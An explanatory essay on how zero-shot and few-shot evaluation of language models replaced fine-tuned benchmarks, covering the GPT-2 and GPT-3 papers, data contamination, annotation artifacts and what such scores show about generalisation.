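# Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation of language models: why it replaced fine-tuned benchmarks and what it shows about generalisation

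## What fine-tuning, zero-shot and few-shot evaluation are

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word or word fragment from what comes before. Developers pre-train the model by running it over a very large general collection of text and adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Researchers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers and an agreed method of scoring. Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation do this without changing the weights. The researcher writes an instruction and, in the few-shot case, a few worked examples into the text that the model receives (the prompt), then scores the output.

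Until about 2019, researchers usually trained a model further on examples from the benchmark, often many thousands of them, before testing it. This extra training is called fine-tuning. Scores with and without fine-tuning are easy to confuse because both are percentages on the same test. But they support different conclusions about generalisation, which is roughly a model's success on things its training did not cover.

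### Fine-tuning and the standard test of 2018 and 2019

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public ranking of models. The split is the most important part. Researchers shuffle a set of labelled examples, hold some back for the test and train the model on the rest, so it can't score well just by memorising answers.

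*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks into one benchmark. In one of them, SST-2, the system must decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences and 1,800 test sentences. Researchers uploaded their systems' predictions to a website for scoring, and the test answers for four of the datasets were private.

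Google's BERT made this procedure famous. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the word fragments and training the model to fill them in. For SST-2, they took a copy of that model, added one small layer that turns its output into a choice between two labels, and updated every weight in the copy on the labelled sentences. They made three passes through the data in batches of 32, which is about 6,300 updates. They chose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) from four candidates by comparing results on a separate development set. The larger version of BERT labelled 94.9% of the test sentences correctly, against 93.2% for the best earlier system in their comparison.

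Researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original pre-trained weights for each dataset. The BERT tested on classifying film reviews was therefore a different model from the BERT tested on judging paraphrases, and BERT's GLUE score is an average over models that were each fine-tuned for one task.

### One sentence under four procedures

The right label for the sentence "Two hours I would gladly have back" is negative. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, defined four ways of getting that label from a model, and its definitions are still used.

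Fine-tuning, the procedure used with BERT, trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of a task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them according to Brown and colleagues. At test time the model receives the sentence with no explanation of the task, because training has already fixed what the task is.

In the few-shot setting the weights stay fixed and the examples move into the prompt, which might run like this:

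> Decide whether each sentence is positive or negative.
>
> A warm film without a dull minute in it. = positive
>
> The cast looks as bored as I was. = negative
>
> *(eight or more further pairs)*
>
> Two hours I would gladly have back. =

The model continues the text, and "negative" counts as a correct answer. Researchers have several ways of turning a continuation into a score, and the choice matters. Each worked example is called a demonstration. Brown and colleagues typically supplied 10 to 100 of them, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 word fragments GPT-3 could process at once.

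A one-shot prompt contains the instruction and a single demonstration. Brown and colleagues treated this as a separate setting because people often receive tasks this way, for instance when a crowd worker gets a description and one example.

A zero-shot prompt also drops the demonstrations, leaving only the instruction and the test sentence. One instruction that Brown and colleagues suggest, "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad", would nearly work for film reviews. They concede that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form the answer should take. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash that doesn't specify the columns.

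| Procedure | Labelled examples of the task | What the model receives at test time | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands or more, in training (67,000 for SST-2) | The test sentence | Yes, before the test |
| Few-shot | Typically 10 to 100, in the prompt | Usually an instruction, then the demonstrations and the test sentence | No |
| One-shot | One, in the prompt | An instruction, one demonstration, the test sentence | No |
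| Zero-shot | None | An instruction and the test sentence | No |

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, describes a single-task system as a model of $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$ and a general one as a model of $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. Fine-tuning holds the task constant, so the model doesn't need to condition on it. A prompted model has to get the task from the prompt, and the same input can need different outputs. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but may be praise in a mascara review.

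Brown and colleagues call this use of the prompt in-context learning, but they mean less by "learning" than the word suggests. Nothing carries over from one test sentence to the next, and they state that their terms are neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

The original GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that its developers had only pre-trained it. The assistants that most people use today are instruction-tuned, which means that their developers have also fine-tuned them on many tasks written as instructions, so that they answer requests directly. Researchers test these models zero-shot too. The term then rules out fine-tuning as part of the test, but not the fine-tuning that the developers did earlier.

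### How "zero-shot" changed its meaning

In a footnote, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that "zero-shot transfer", an existing name for the whole approach, is "potentially ambiguous". The term covered any test without weight updates, so a model could be called "zero-shot" even when its prompt contained several demonstrations. They resolved this by counting the demonstrations in the prompt. An older ambiguity remained, because "zero-shot" already had a meaning in machine learning that concerned training data.

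In 2009, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, used "zero-shot learning" to mean predicting classes that were missing from the training set. Their classifier first predicts properties of the input, then looks up the class whose known properties match best. With five yes-or-no properties (furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous, slow-moving), a dog is the point {1, 1, 0, 1, 0}, and a system that can detect fur and tails has a fair chance of naming a dog without any training pictures of dogs. Their experiment used brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 different words. They trained the system on the scans for 58 words, then had it match each held-out scan to one of the two remaining words. With properties supplied by human raters, it was right 80.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

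"Zero" here is the number of training examples for a class, which anyone can verify by comparing the list of training classes with the list of test classes. Computer vision researchers took this check seriously. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) count it as a violation to tune a method's settings on the test classes, or even to extract image features with a network pre-trained on pictures of those classes. Under that rule, few results from a model pre-trained on a large part of the public web could be called zero-shot on a task as common as sentiment classification.

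The meaning of "zero-shot" then loosened in stages. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) contrasted the existing definition, under which a system trains on some labels and must also handle others, with a broader one they proposed, which still restricted training but required that the system never get labelled data for any of the test labels. Radford and colleagues, in the same year, used the term to mean that they had not changed the model's parameters or architecture for the task. In vision, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, uses the term "in a broader sense" for generalisation to unseen datasets, which it treats as a proxy for unseen tasks. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, credit CLIP with moving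 the goal from unseen classes to unseen tasks entirely. The CLIP paper claims less than this, warning that on a dataset such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that corresponds to no obvious real-world task, its test measures robustness to a new source of images more than an ability to take on new tasks.

For language models, "zero-shot" now usually means that the prompt contains no demonstrations, as in the table above. Some researchers, including Li and Flanigan (2024) in *Task Contamination*, also require that the model has seen no examples of the task during training. A model can easily meet the first definition but not the second, and a published score labelled "zero-shot" normally indicates only that the first was met.

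### What a test score estimates

The gap between the two definitions has a formal side. Suppose a test set holds $n$ items $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its correct answer, and suppose they are random draws from some source $D$. For SST-2, $D$ would be sentences from a certain body of film reviews, with labels from certain annotators. Let $\ell$ be 1 when the model $f$ gets an item wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The error on the test set is

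$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

while the quantity that researchers want is the expected error on fresh draws from the same source,

$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating a model's test accuracy as an estimate of its true accuracy on the source of the test items. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. BERT's error rate was 5.1% on about 1,800 sentences, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point, so its true accuracy on that source is probably between 94% and 96%.

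In this ordinary case, the researcher also knows what data the model generalised from. The researcher trained it on 67,000 examples drawn from $D$ and tested it on new examples from $D$, so the score measures only how well the model generalises to new examples from the same distribution.

A prompted model's training data come from a pre-training collection $P$ rather than from $D$. The test score can still be a fair estimate of $R_D(f)$, provided that the test items are not in $P$, but it no longer establishes how far the test data differ from the training data. Suppose a model scores 95% zero-shot on SST-2. If $P$ contained the test sentences with their labels (test contamination), the estimate is worthless. If $P$ contained the 67,000 training sentences, or thousands of other film reviews printed next to a star rating (task contamination), the estimate stands, but pre-training included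 the equivalent of fine-tuning on the task. If $P$ contained plenty of opinionated prose but nothing that pairs a passage with a verdict, 95% would be remarkable. The score therefore shows generalisation only to the extent that someone knows how $P$ and $D$ overlap.

A small overlap would be easy to miss. GPT-2's pre-training text came to 40 gigabytes, and the whole SST-2 training set, at a generous 100 bytes per sentence, would take up about one part in 6,000 of that. Demonstrations in a few-shot prompt also normally come from the benchmark's own training set, so they give the model a handful of known draws from $D$ on top of whatever $P$ contained.

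Hupkes and colleagues describe every generalisation test through three distributions, one each for pre-training, task-specific training and testing. In-context learning has no task-specific training, so what a test shows about generalisation depends entirely on how the pre-training and test distributions are related. They use the label "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that training and test data differ, and they list the GPT-3 paper as an example. Brown and colleagues did search their training data for copies of test items, but such a search doesn't reveal how much practice at the *task* the data contained.

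Mehta and Harchaoui analyse this problem mathematically for image-and-text models. They compare a predictor that learns directly from labelled examples in $D$ with one that relies on pre-training and a prompt. The difference has three sources: how badly the prompts fit the pre-training and test distributions, how much information about the answer is lost when a caption stands in for an image, and the error from having finite data. More data reduces only the last. Unlike some earlier theory, their analysis does not assume that pre-training and test inputs have the same distribution. For CIFAR-10, that assumption would mean that pictures on the internet look on average like CIFAR-10 pictures.

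Some zero-shot results avoid this problem. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a vision model on 868 hours of first-person video from young children and then tested whether it could identify which of two points in a scene was further away, with no task-specific training. It was right more than 90% of the time. Raw video contains no depth labels, so $P$ fairly clearly lacked labelled examples of the task. This is harder to establish for text, because a sentence with its sentiment label is also text and can appear anywhere in a web crawl.

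### Four senses of "unseen"

When someone writes that a model succeeded on something unseen, they may mean an unseen item, dataset, task type or skill.

The least demanding form of generalisation is to new examples of a task the model was trained on. BERT had not been trained on the SST-2 test sentences, but it had been fine-tuned on tens of thousands of sentences from the same collection of reviews, with the same two labels.

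When a model is tested on a new dataset for the same task, the test items are out-of-distribution data because they come from a different source. GLUE includes such a test in its MNLI task, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences come from ten sources, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. One part of the test draws on the sources used in training, and the other draws on the remaining sources. The larger BERT model scored 86.7% on the first part and 85.9% on the second, so on this task the change of source lowered its score by less than a point.

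A task type is new if training included no examples of that kind of problem. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on datasets like MNLI, then used it to label texts by topic, emotion and the kind of emergency described, with no labelled examples for any of these. They rewrote each label as a claim, such as "this text is about sports", and had the model decide whether the text implied it. Whether this is a new task type or the old one reworded depends on where one draws the boundary between tasks, and there is no agreed way to draw it. Literal novelty is also easy to achieve. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) observes that if tasks vary along a continuous scale, every test task is almost surely one that training never included. Such a task may still be nearly identical to one that training did include.

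In the most demanding sense, a task is new if it requires a new skill, meaning that the underlying operation itself was missing from training. This is separate from the last sense, because a model might never have seen "label this sentence positive or negative" as an exercise and still have everything it needs to do it. Predicting the next sentence of a review already requires some idea of whether the reviewer liked the film. Brown and colleagues aimed for something like a new skill when they had GPT-3 unscramble the letters of words, or use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. They judged, without measuring $P$, that these tasks were "unlikely to be directly contained in the training set". Psycholinguists have long used invented words in the same way, to find out whether a child who hears a new noun can form its plural. Hupkes and colleagues point out that this test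 works poorly for large language models, because nobody can tell whether the supposedly new word was new without access to the training data.

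## The reasons given in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers

Three papers from 2018 already had most of the elements of zero-shot evaluation of language models, although the GPT-2 paper of 2019 is usually treated as the starting point. The 2018 papers skipped fine-tuning for quite different reasons.

### Precursors in 2018

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series. The researchers pre-trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, fine-tuned it for each benchmark and beat the best earlier results on 9 out of 12. They hypothesised that pre-training helped because a model gets better at predicting text partly by learning to perform tasks. If so, some ability should appear before any fine-tuning. To look for it in SST-2, a film-review task, they added the word "very" to the end of each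 sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For multiple-choice questions about a passage, they took the answer with the highest average log-probability per word fragment. The accuracy of these methods rose steadily over the course of pre-training. The researchers plotted it in one chart in their analysis, but their results tables contained only fine-tuned scores.

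Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, skipped fine-tuning because they had almost nothing to fine-tune on. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, what is too big? Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and had a language model score the two sentences. The version that usually worked better compared only the probability of the words after the substitution:

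$$P(\text{is too big} \mid \ldots\text{because the trophy}) \quad \text{against} \quad P(\text{is too big} \mid \ldots\text{because the suitcase}).$$

A combination of 14 models got 63.7% right. Guessing gets 50%, and the best earlier system, which used labelled data and knowledge bases, got 52.8%.

Some of this gain came from using the test questions to choose the training text. Trinh and Le ranked pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by how many word sequences they shared with the test questions, and kept the top 0.1%. A single model trained on those pages scored 62.6%, while the same kind of model trained without this selection scored 56.4%, a difference of 17 questions. The selection didn't use the answers, but it is an early case of what researchers now call training on the test task, which means using knowledge of an evaluation to shape the training.

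The third precursor introduced the idea of writing the task itself as text. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) rewrote every example in ten datasets as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context is the English sentence. A single model with no task-specific components learned all ten tasks. Without training on the following datasets, it scored 62% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that poses the same inference problem as MNLI, and 82.1% and 80.8% on Amazon and Yelp reviews. Its performance fell only slightly when labels such as "positive" and "negative" were replaced with new ones such as "happy" and "angry". However, the model had already trained on both types of task, using labelled examples from MNLI and from film reviews classified by sentiment.

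### The argument of the GPT-2 paper

Radford and colleagues began by criticising the systems of their time, which they called "narrow experts". These systems did well on held-out examples from the source they had trained on but behaved erratically on other inputs. Radford and colleagues suspected that training on one task and one source of data at a time was a major cause, but none of their experiments tested this directly.

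An obvious remedy is to train one system on many tasks, as McCann and colleagues had done. But when a system has to generalise across tasks, each dataset with its objective counts as only one training example. The two most ambitious efforts up to then had used 10 and 17 of these, while machine learning systems typically need hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well. Building that many datasets by hand looked very hard.

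So they looked for tasks that nobody had to build. A general system has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and the Decathlon had shown that ordinary text can carry all three parts. A translation example becomes a sequence consisting of the words "translate to french", an English text and its French version. Write $t$ for the description of the task, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output. By the chain rule of probability, a language model's loss on the whole sequence splits into three terms:

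$$-\log p(t, x, y) = -\log p(t) - \log p(x \mid t) - \log p(y \mid x, t).$$

Pre-training reduces the sum on the left, while supervised training on the task reduces only the last term on the right. A model that predicted such sequences as well as possible would minimise every term, so it would also perform the task as well as possible. Radford and colleagues made this point by saying that the supervised objective is the pre-training objective evaluated on part of the sequence. They added that the problem is whether training gets close to that minimum. In preliminary experiments with sequences of this kind, large enough language models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

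A language model can learn a task from ordinary text only if the text contains demonstrations of it, and hardly anyone writes "translate to french" before a sentence on a web page. The GPT-2 paper's argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that people demonstrate tasks in passing, in forms a model can learn from. As evidence, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" includes a table of translations between English and French from GPT-2's training text. In one, a person who hates the word "perfume" remarks that it is "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Another gives the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" followed by "Patented without government warranty". A third, from a news story about a Canadian election candidate's deleted post, quotes a French saying about lies and then translates it. Nobody wrote these passages as training examples, but each contains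 a text, its translation and a few words indicating how the two are related.

Radford and colleagues wanted the training text to include demonstrations of as many tasks as possible, in as many settings as possible. They called Trinh and Le's approach of selecting pages pragmatic, but wanted to avoid assuming in advance which tasks the model would face. They instead collected pages from links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three "karma", a rough sign that other users found them worthwhile. After cleaning, about 8 million documents remained.

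Radford and colleagues expected GPT-2 to perform tasks zero-shot because examples of those tasks occur in its training data. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to "infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in natural language sequences" because doing so improves its predictions. If this is right, a good zero-shot translation score is evidence that the training data contained translations. "Zero-shot" therefore did not mean that the task was absent from training, although the label tends to suggest it. Li and Flanigan use a stricter definition, under which a result is not zero-shot if the training data contains examples of the task, and this rules out the mechanism that Radford and colleagues proposed. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from the training data, because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, and searched the rest for overlap with test items. Both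 precautions concern copies of the test material and leave the demonstrations of the tasks in place.

### What GPT-2 could do

In its best-known result, GPT-2 beat the best published scores on 7 out of 8 language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. Most of these scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, which predates the modern web, GPT-2 scored 35.8, against a previous best of 46.5. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where GPT-2 scored 42.2 and the best earlier model 21.8. This dataset has the most training text of the eight, so models gain the most from training on it, and its sentences are shuffled, which removes any longer context. Because pre-training already trains a model to predict text, these results show generalisation to unseen datasets but are little evidence of generalisation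 to unseen tasks.

Reading comprehension is a better test of the argument. In the CoQA benchmark, a system answers each question in a conversation about a passage, given the passage and the conversation so far. The metric, F1, measures word overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers. GPT-2 received the passage, the conversation and the marker "A:", and scored 55. That equalled or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. A fine-tuned system based on BERT was close to the human score of 89. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" reports that GPT-2 often relied on simple heuristics, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. So a model can take shortcuts even on a benchmark it was not trained on.

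Summarisation went worse, although the prompt illustrates the theory well. The researchers put "TL;DR:" after each news article, an internet abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") that people write before a short summary, and took the first three sentences that GPT-2 generated. These summaries averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.6 for its first three sentences. Without the abbreviation, GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the prompt clearly gave the model some information about the task, even though the summaries were poor.

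The naturally occurring demonstrations should explain GPT-2's translation results more directly than its other results. Radford and colleagues had filtered out non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with reference translations, when translating French into English. This was better than several earlier systems that had learned without paired translations, but far below the best of them, which scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution with an automatically derived dictionary. The prompts contained example sentence pairs, so Brown and colleagues' later terms would make the test few-shot.

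GPT-2 did worst on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries from search-engine users, it answered 4.1% correctly, again with examples in the prompt. Systems that could look up documents got 30 to 50% right. Larger models did better. The smallest of the four models in the paper, with 117 million weights to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, did no better than the 1.0% that comes from always giving the most common answer to each type of question ("who", "what", "where" and so on).

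Radford and colleagues wrote that zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes, and they planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on GLUE and the Decathlon next. They used zero-shot scores as evidence about what pre-training teaches a model and did not propose them as a replacement for fine-tuned benchmarks.

### Three reasons for giving up fine-tuning

A year later, in the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues argued against fine-tuning itself. They objected that models such as BERT have a general design but still need a separate dataset for every task, and they gave three reasons for removing that need.

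"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, gives one practical reason: needing a large labelled dataset for every new task limits what language models can be used for. Useful language tasks range from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and for many of them it is hard to collect thousands of labelled examples. This argument is about the usefulness of models, so it would hold even if fine-tuned scores were perfectly accurate.

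Another reason was the comparison with people, who can usually do a new language task after a brief instruction or a couple of examples. Brown and colleagues saw the lack of this ability as a conceptual limitation of existing methods. They also saw it as a practical one, since people switch between tasks all the time, for instance by adding up some numbers during a long conversation. They concluded that one-shot and sometimes zero-shot tests were the fairest comparison with human performance.

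The remaining reason is that fine-tuned scores may be misleading. A spurious pattern is a feature of the data that correlates with the right answer but isn't a reason for it. Brown and colleagues argued that a model is more likely to exploit such patterns when it is larger and its training data is narrower. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning creates both conditions, because developers make the model large so that it can absorb the web and then train it on one small, uniform dataset. A fine-tuned model might therefore match people on a benchmark but be much worse than them at the task itself. As evidence, Brown and colleagues cited two studies of what fine-tuned and other supervised models had learned.

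### Annotation artifacts

To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one that must be true given the caption, one that might be true and one that can't be true. A system tested on SNLI gets the caption and one of these sentences, and has to tell which kind of sentence it is. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. Without the captions, it couldn't judge whether one sentence followed from another, but it still got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label.

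The classifier could do this because the workers had habits, which the researchers called annotation artifacts. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" pointed to contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many photos showed dogs. Vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" marked sentences that had to be true. To write a sentence that might be true, workers added a purpose or a cause, which also made the sentence longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and its three model answers mentioned "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets on a couch.

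Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into easy items, which their classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its real ability is hard to judge from these scores, because the wording of the hard items suggests the wrong label. Using such cues at all lowers a system's score on those items, and a system that used nothing else would have failed nearly all of them. The artifacts inflated the overall score but don't account for all of it.

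MNLI had the same problem on a smaller scale. The classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair scored 53.9% on the sources used in training and 52.3% on the other sources, against about 35% for always choosing the most common label. The artifacts barely weaken on new sources because crowd workers wrote the sentences in the same way for every source. Testing on new sources therefore can't expose a model's reliance on these artifacts, so BERT's loss of less than a point when the sources change, described in the previous section, may not reflect good generalisation to out-of-distribution data.

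The problem remains when language models write the sentence pairs instead of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the second sentence also did well on these pairs. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs did better on another model's pairs than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share patterns that are less common in the crowd workers' writing.

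Niven and Kao (2019) describe a more extreme case, involving BERT itself, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item in the benchmark they studied has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and the system must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao because the benchmark supplies only 1,210 training examples and none of the necessary background knowledge about subjects such as search engines and monopolies.

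When they gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, it had no argument to understand, but its best run still scored 71%. The clearest cue they found was the word "not". It appears in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and in those items the assumption that contains it is correct 61% of the time. In the test set, however, that assumption is correct only 52% of the time, so the word can't fully explain BERT's score. BERT must have been combining many weaker cues.

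Niven and Kao then removed the cues by adding a twin of every item with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became the right answer. Any word that favours an answer in the original counts equally against it in the twin. BERT's best run dropped to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing. They concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". The balanced test is stronger evidence for this than the 71% figure, which comes from comparing the best of 20 runs under each condition.

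A prompt should reduce this danger because it contains too few examples for a model to detect the pattern reliably. In a few-shot prompt with 32 items from this benchmark, the word "not" would appear in only one of the two assumptions in about 20 items, and in the correct one in about 12 of those, which could easily happen by chance. A model fine-tuned on all 1,210 items can detect the pattern. Brown and colleagues acknowledged an exception for spurious patterns that are common across the whole pre-training collection, and negation and contradiction probably go together in plenty of ordinary text. The flawed items also remain in the benchmark however one tests the model. Brown and colleagues didn't test this argument for GPT-3, which would have required fine-tuning it, and the relevant experiments came later.

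### GPT-3's scores

When Brown and colleagues began work on GPT-3, prompted models still scored far below the best systems. They noted that GPT-2's score of 55 on CoQA was by then more than 35 points behind. But language models had improved smoothly as they grew, and Brown and colleagues reasoned that if in-context learning depends on many skills stored in a model's weights, it might improve in the same way. To test this, they trained GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

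On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions it had to answer without looking anything up, it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. The table below lists these with some of Brown and colleagues' other results, including several where GPT-3 did badly.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
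|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | Answer questions in a conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | Answer search queries from memory | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Winogrande | Resolve pronouns in deliberately difficult sentences | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
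| DROP (F1) | Count and calculate from a passage | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE, high school | Answer multiple-choice English exam questions | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-3's most impressive result in the table is on TriviaQA. The fine-tuned system that scored 68.0% could search 21 million documents, and the best fine-tuned system without access to documents scored 60.5%, less than GPT-3 with no demonstrations. GPT-3 compared worst with fine-tuned systems on RACE, where they scored about twice as much, and on DROP, where they scored more than twice as much. Demonstrations nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions but added almost nothing on RACE. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" attributes the gain on WebQuestions to a style of question or answer that was unusual for GPT-3.

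Demonstrations help partly by showing the model what form an answer should take. On LAMBADA, a system reads a passage and predicts the last word of its final sentence. GPT-2 often gave words that continued the sentence sensibly but couldn't end it, because nothing in its input indicated that only one word was missing. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as filling in a blank and put solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 then scored 86.4%, up from 76.2% zero-shot. With only one example it scored 72.5%, which was worse than with none. Brown and colleagues left open whether demonstrations can also teach a model a new task.

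"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" makes a broader comparison using SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, just above a fine-tuned BERT-Large at 69.0 and far below the best fine-tuned result, 89.0. GPT-3 received only 256 labelled examples in total, whereas BERT was trained on about 125,000. In a separate run on the development data, GPT-3 passed BERT's overall score with fewer than eight demonstrations per task. The comparison is much less favourable to GPT-3 on model size. It has several hundred times as many weights as BERT, and on the two tasks where it came closest to the best result, that result came from a fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights, a sixteenth of GPT-3's size.

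GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the eight tasks, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, and guessing scores 50%. Trying several different phrasings did not help much. GPT-3 also did poorly on ANLI, a set of inference problems like SNLI's, which its creators collected in three rounds by looking for items that existing models got wrong. All the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance, around 33%. The full model with demonstrations closed almost half the gap between chance and the best published score on the third round, but it did little better than chance across the benchmark as a whole.

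Both tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, and Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be GPT-3's design. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first text before it has seen the second, whereas BERT reads in both directions at once. They expected a two-directional model of the same size to do better than GPT-3 after fine-tuning. They didn't fine-tune any models, though they called fine-tuning GPT-3 a promising direction for future work. As a result, every comparison in the paper between prompting and fine-tuning also compares models with different sizes, designs and training data. A low score on WiC could mean that GPT-3 lacked the ability or that prompting was a poor way to bring it out, and no experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

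"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" places fine-tuning, few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot on a spectrum by how much task-specific data each relies on. It treats the last three "not as competing alternatives, but as different problem settings", which trade performance on a particular benchmark against the number of examples needed. If the same view extends to fine-tuning, the scores of 71.8 with 256 examples and 89.0 with many thousands are results for different problems, and they don't show that one method is better.

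### Two other criticisms of the fine-tuned test

Other critics of fine-tuned benchmarks at the time drew different conclusions. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama and colleagues (2019) shared the worry about artifacts and found that models were overfitting to the "quirks of particular datasets". They still wanted to train models on new tasks, but also to measure how quickly the models learned them. If two systems reach the same final accuracy, one after 1,000 examples and the other after 100,000, the standard test ranks them as equal, whereas a measure of learning speed would rank the first well above the second.

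Brown and colleagues' charts of accuracy against the number of demonstrations are somewhat similar, since they also show how much a model gains from each additional example. They cover a much shorter range, because a prompt holds a hundred examples at most. A zero-shot score measures only the model's accuracy before it sees any demonstrations, so it doesn't show how quickly the model learns.

*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020), published the same month as the GPT-3 paper, divides the usual procedure into three stages: pre-training on "a corpus of arbitrary size", fine-tuning on a dataset for one task, and testing on data from the same distribution. Linzen objects that the last two stages reward models for learning the fine statistical detail of one dataset, whether or not that detail holds for the task elsewhere. This objection is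 close to the argument from artifacts.

Linzen also argued that if developers can pre-train on as much text as they like, a ranking of models mixes the quality of a design with the quantity of data behind it, and favours designs that can absorb enormous amounts of text. People learn a language from several orders of magnitude less text. Linzen wanted tests that reward models for generalising as quickly and robustly as people do, to supplement or replace the standard procedure.

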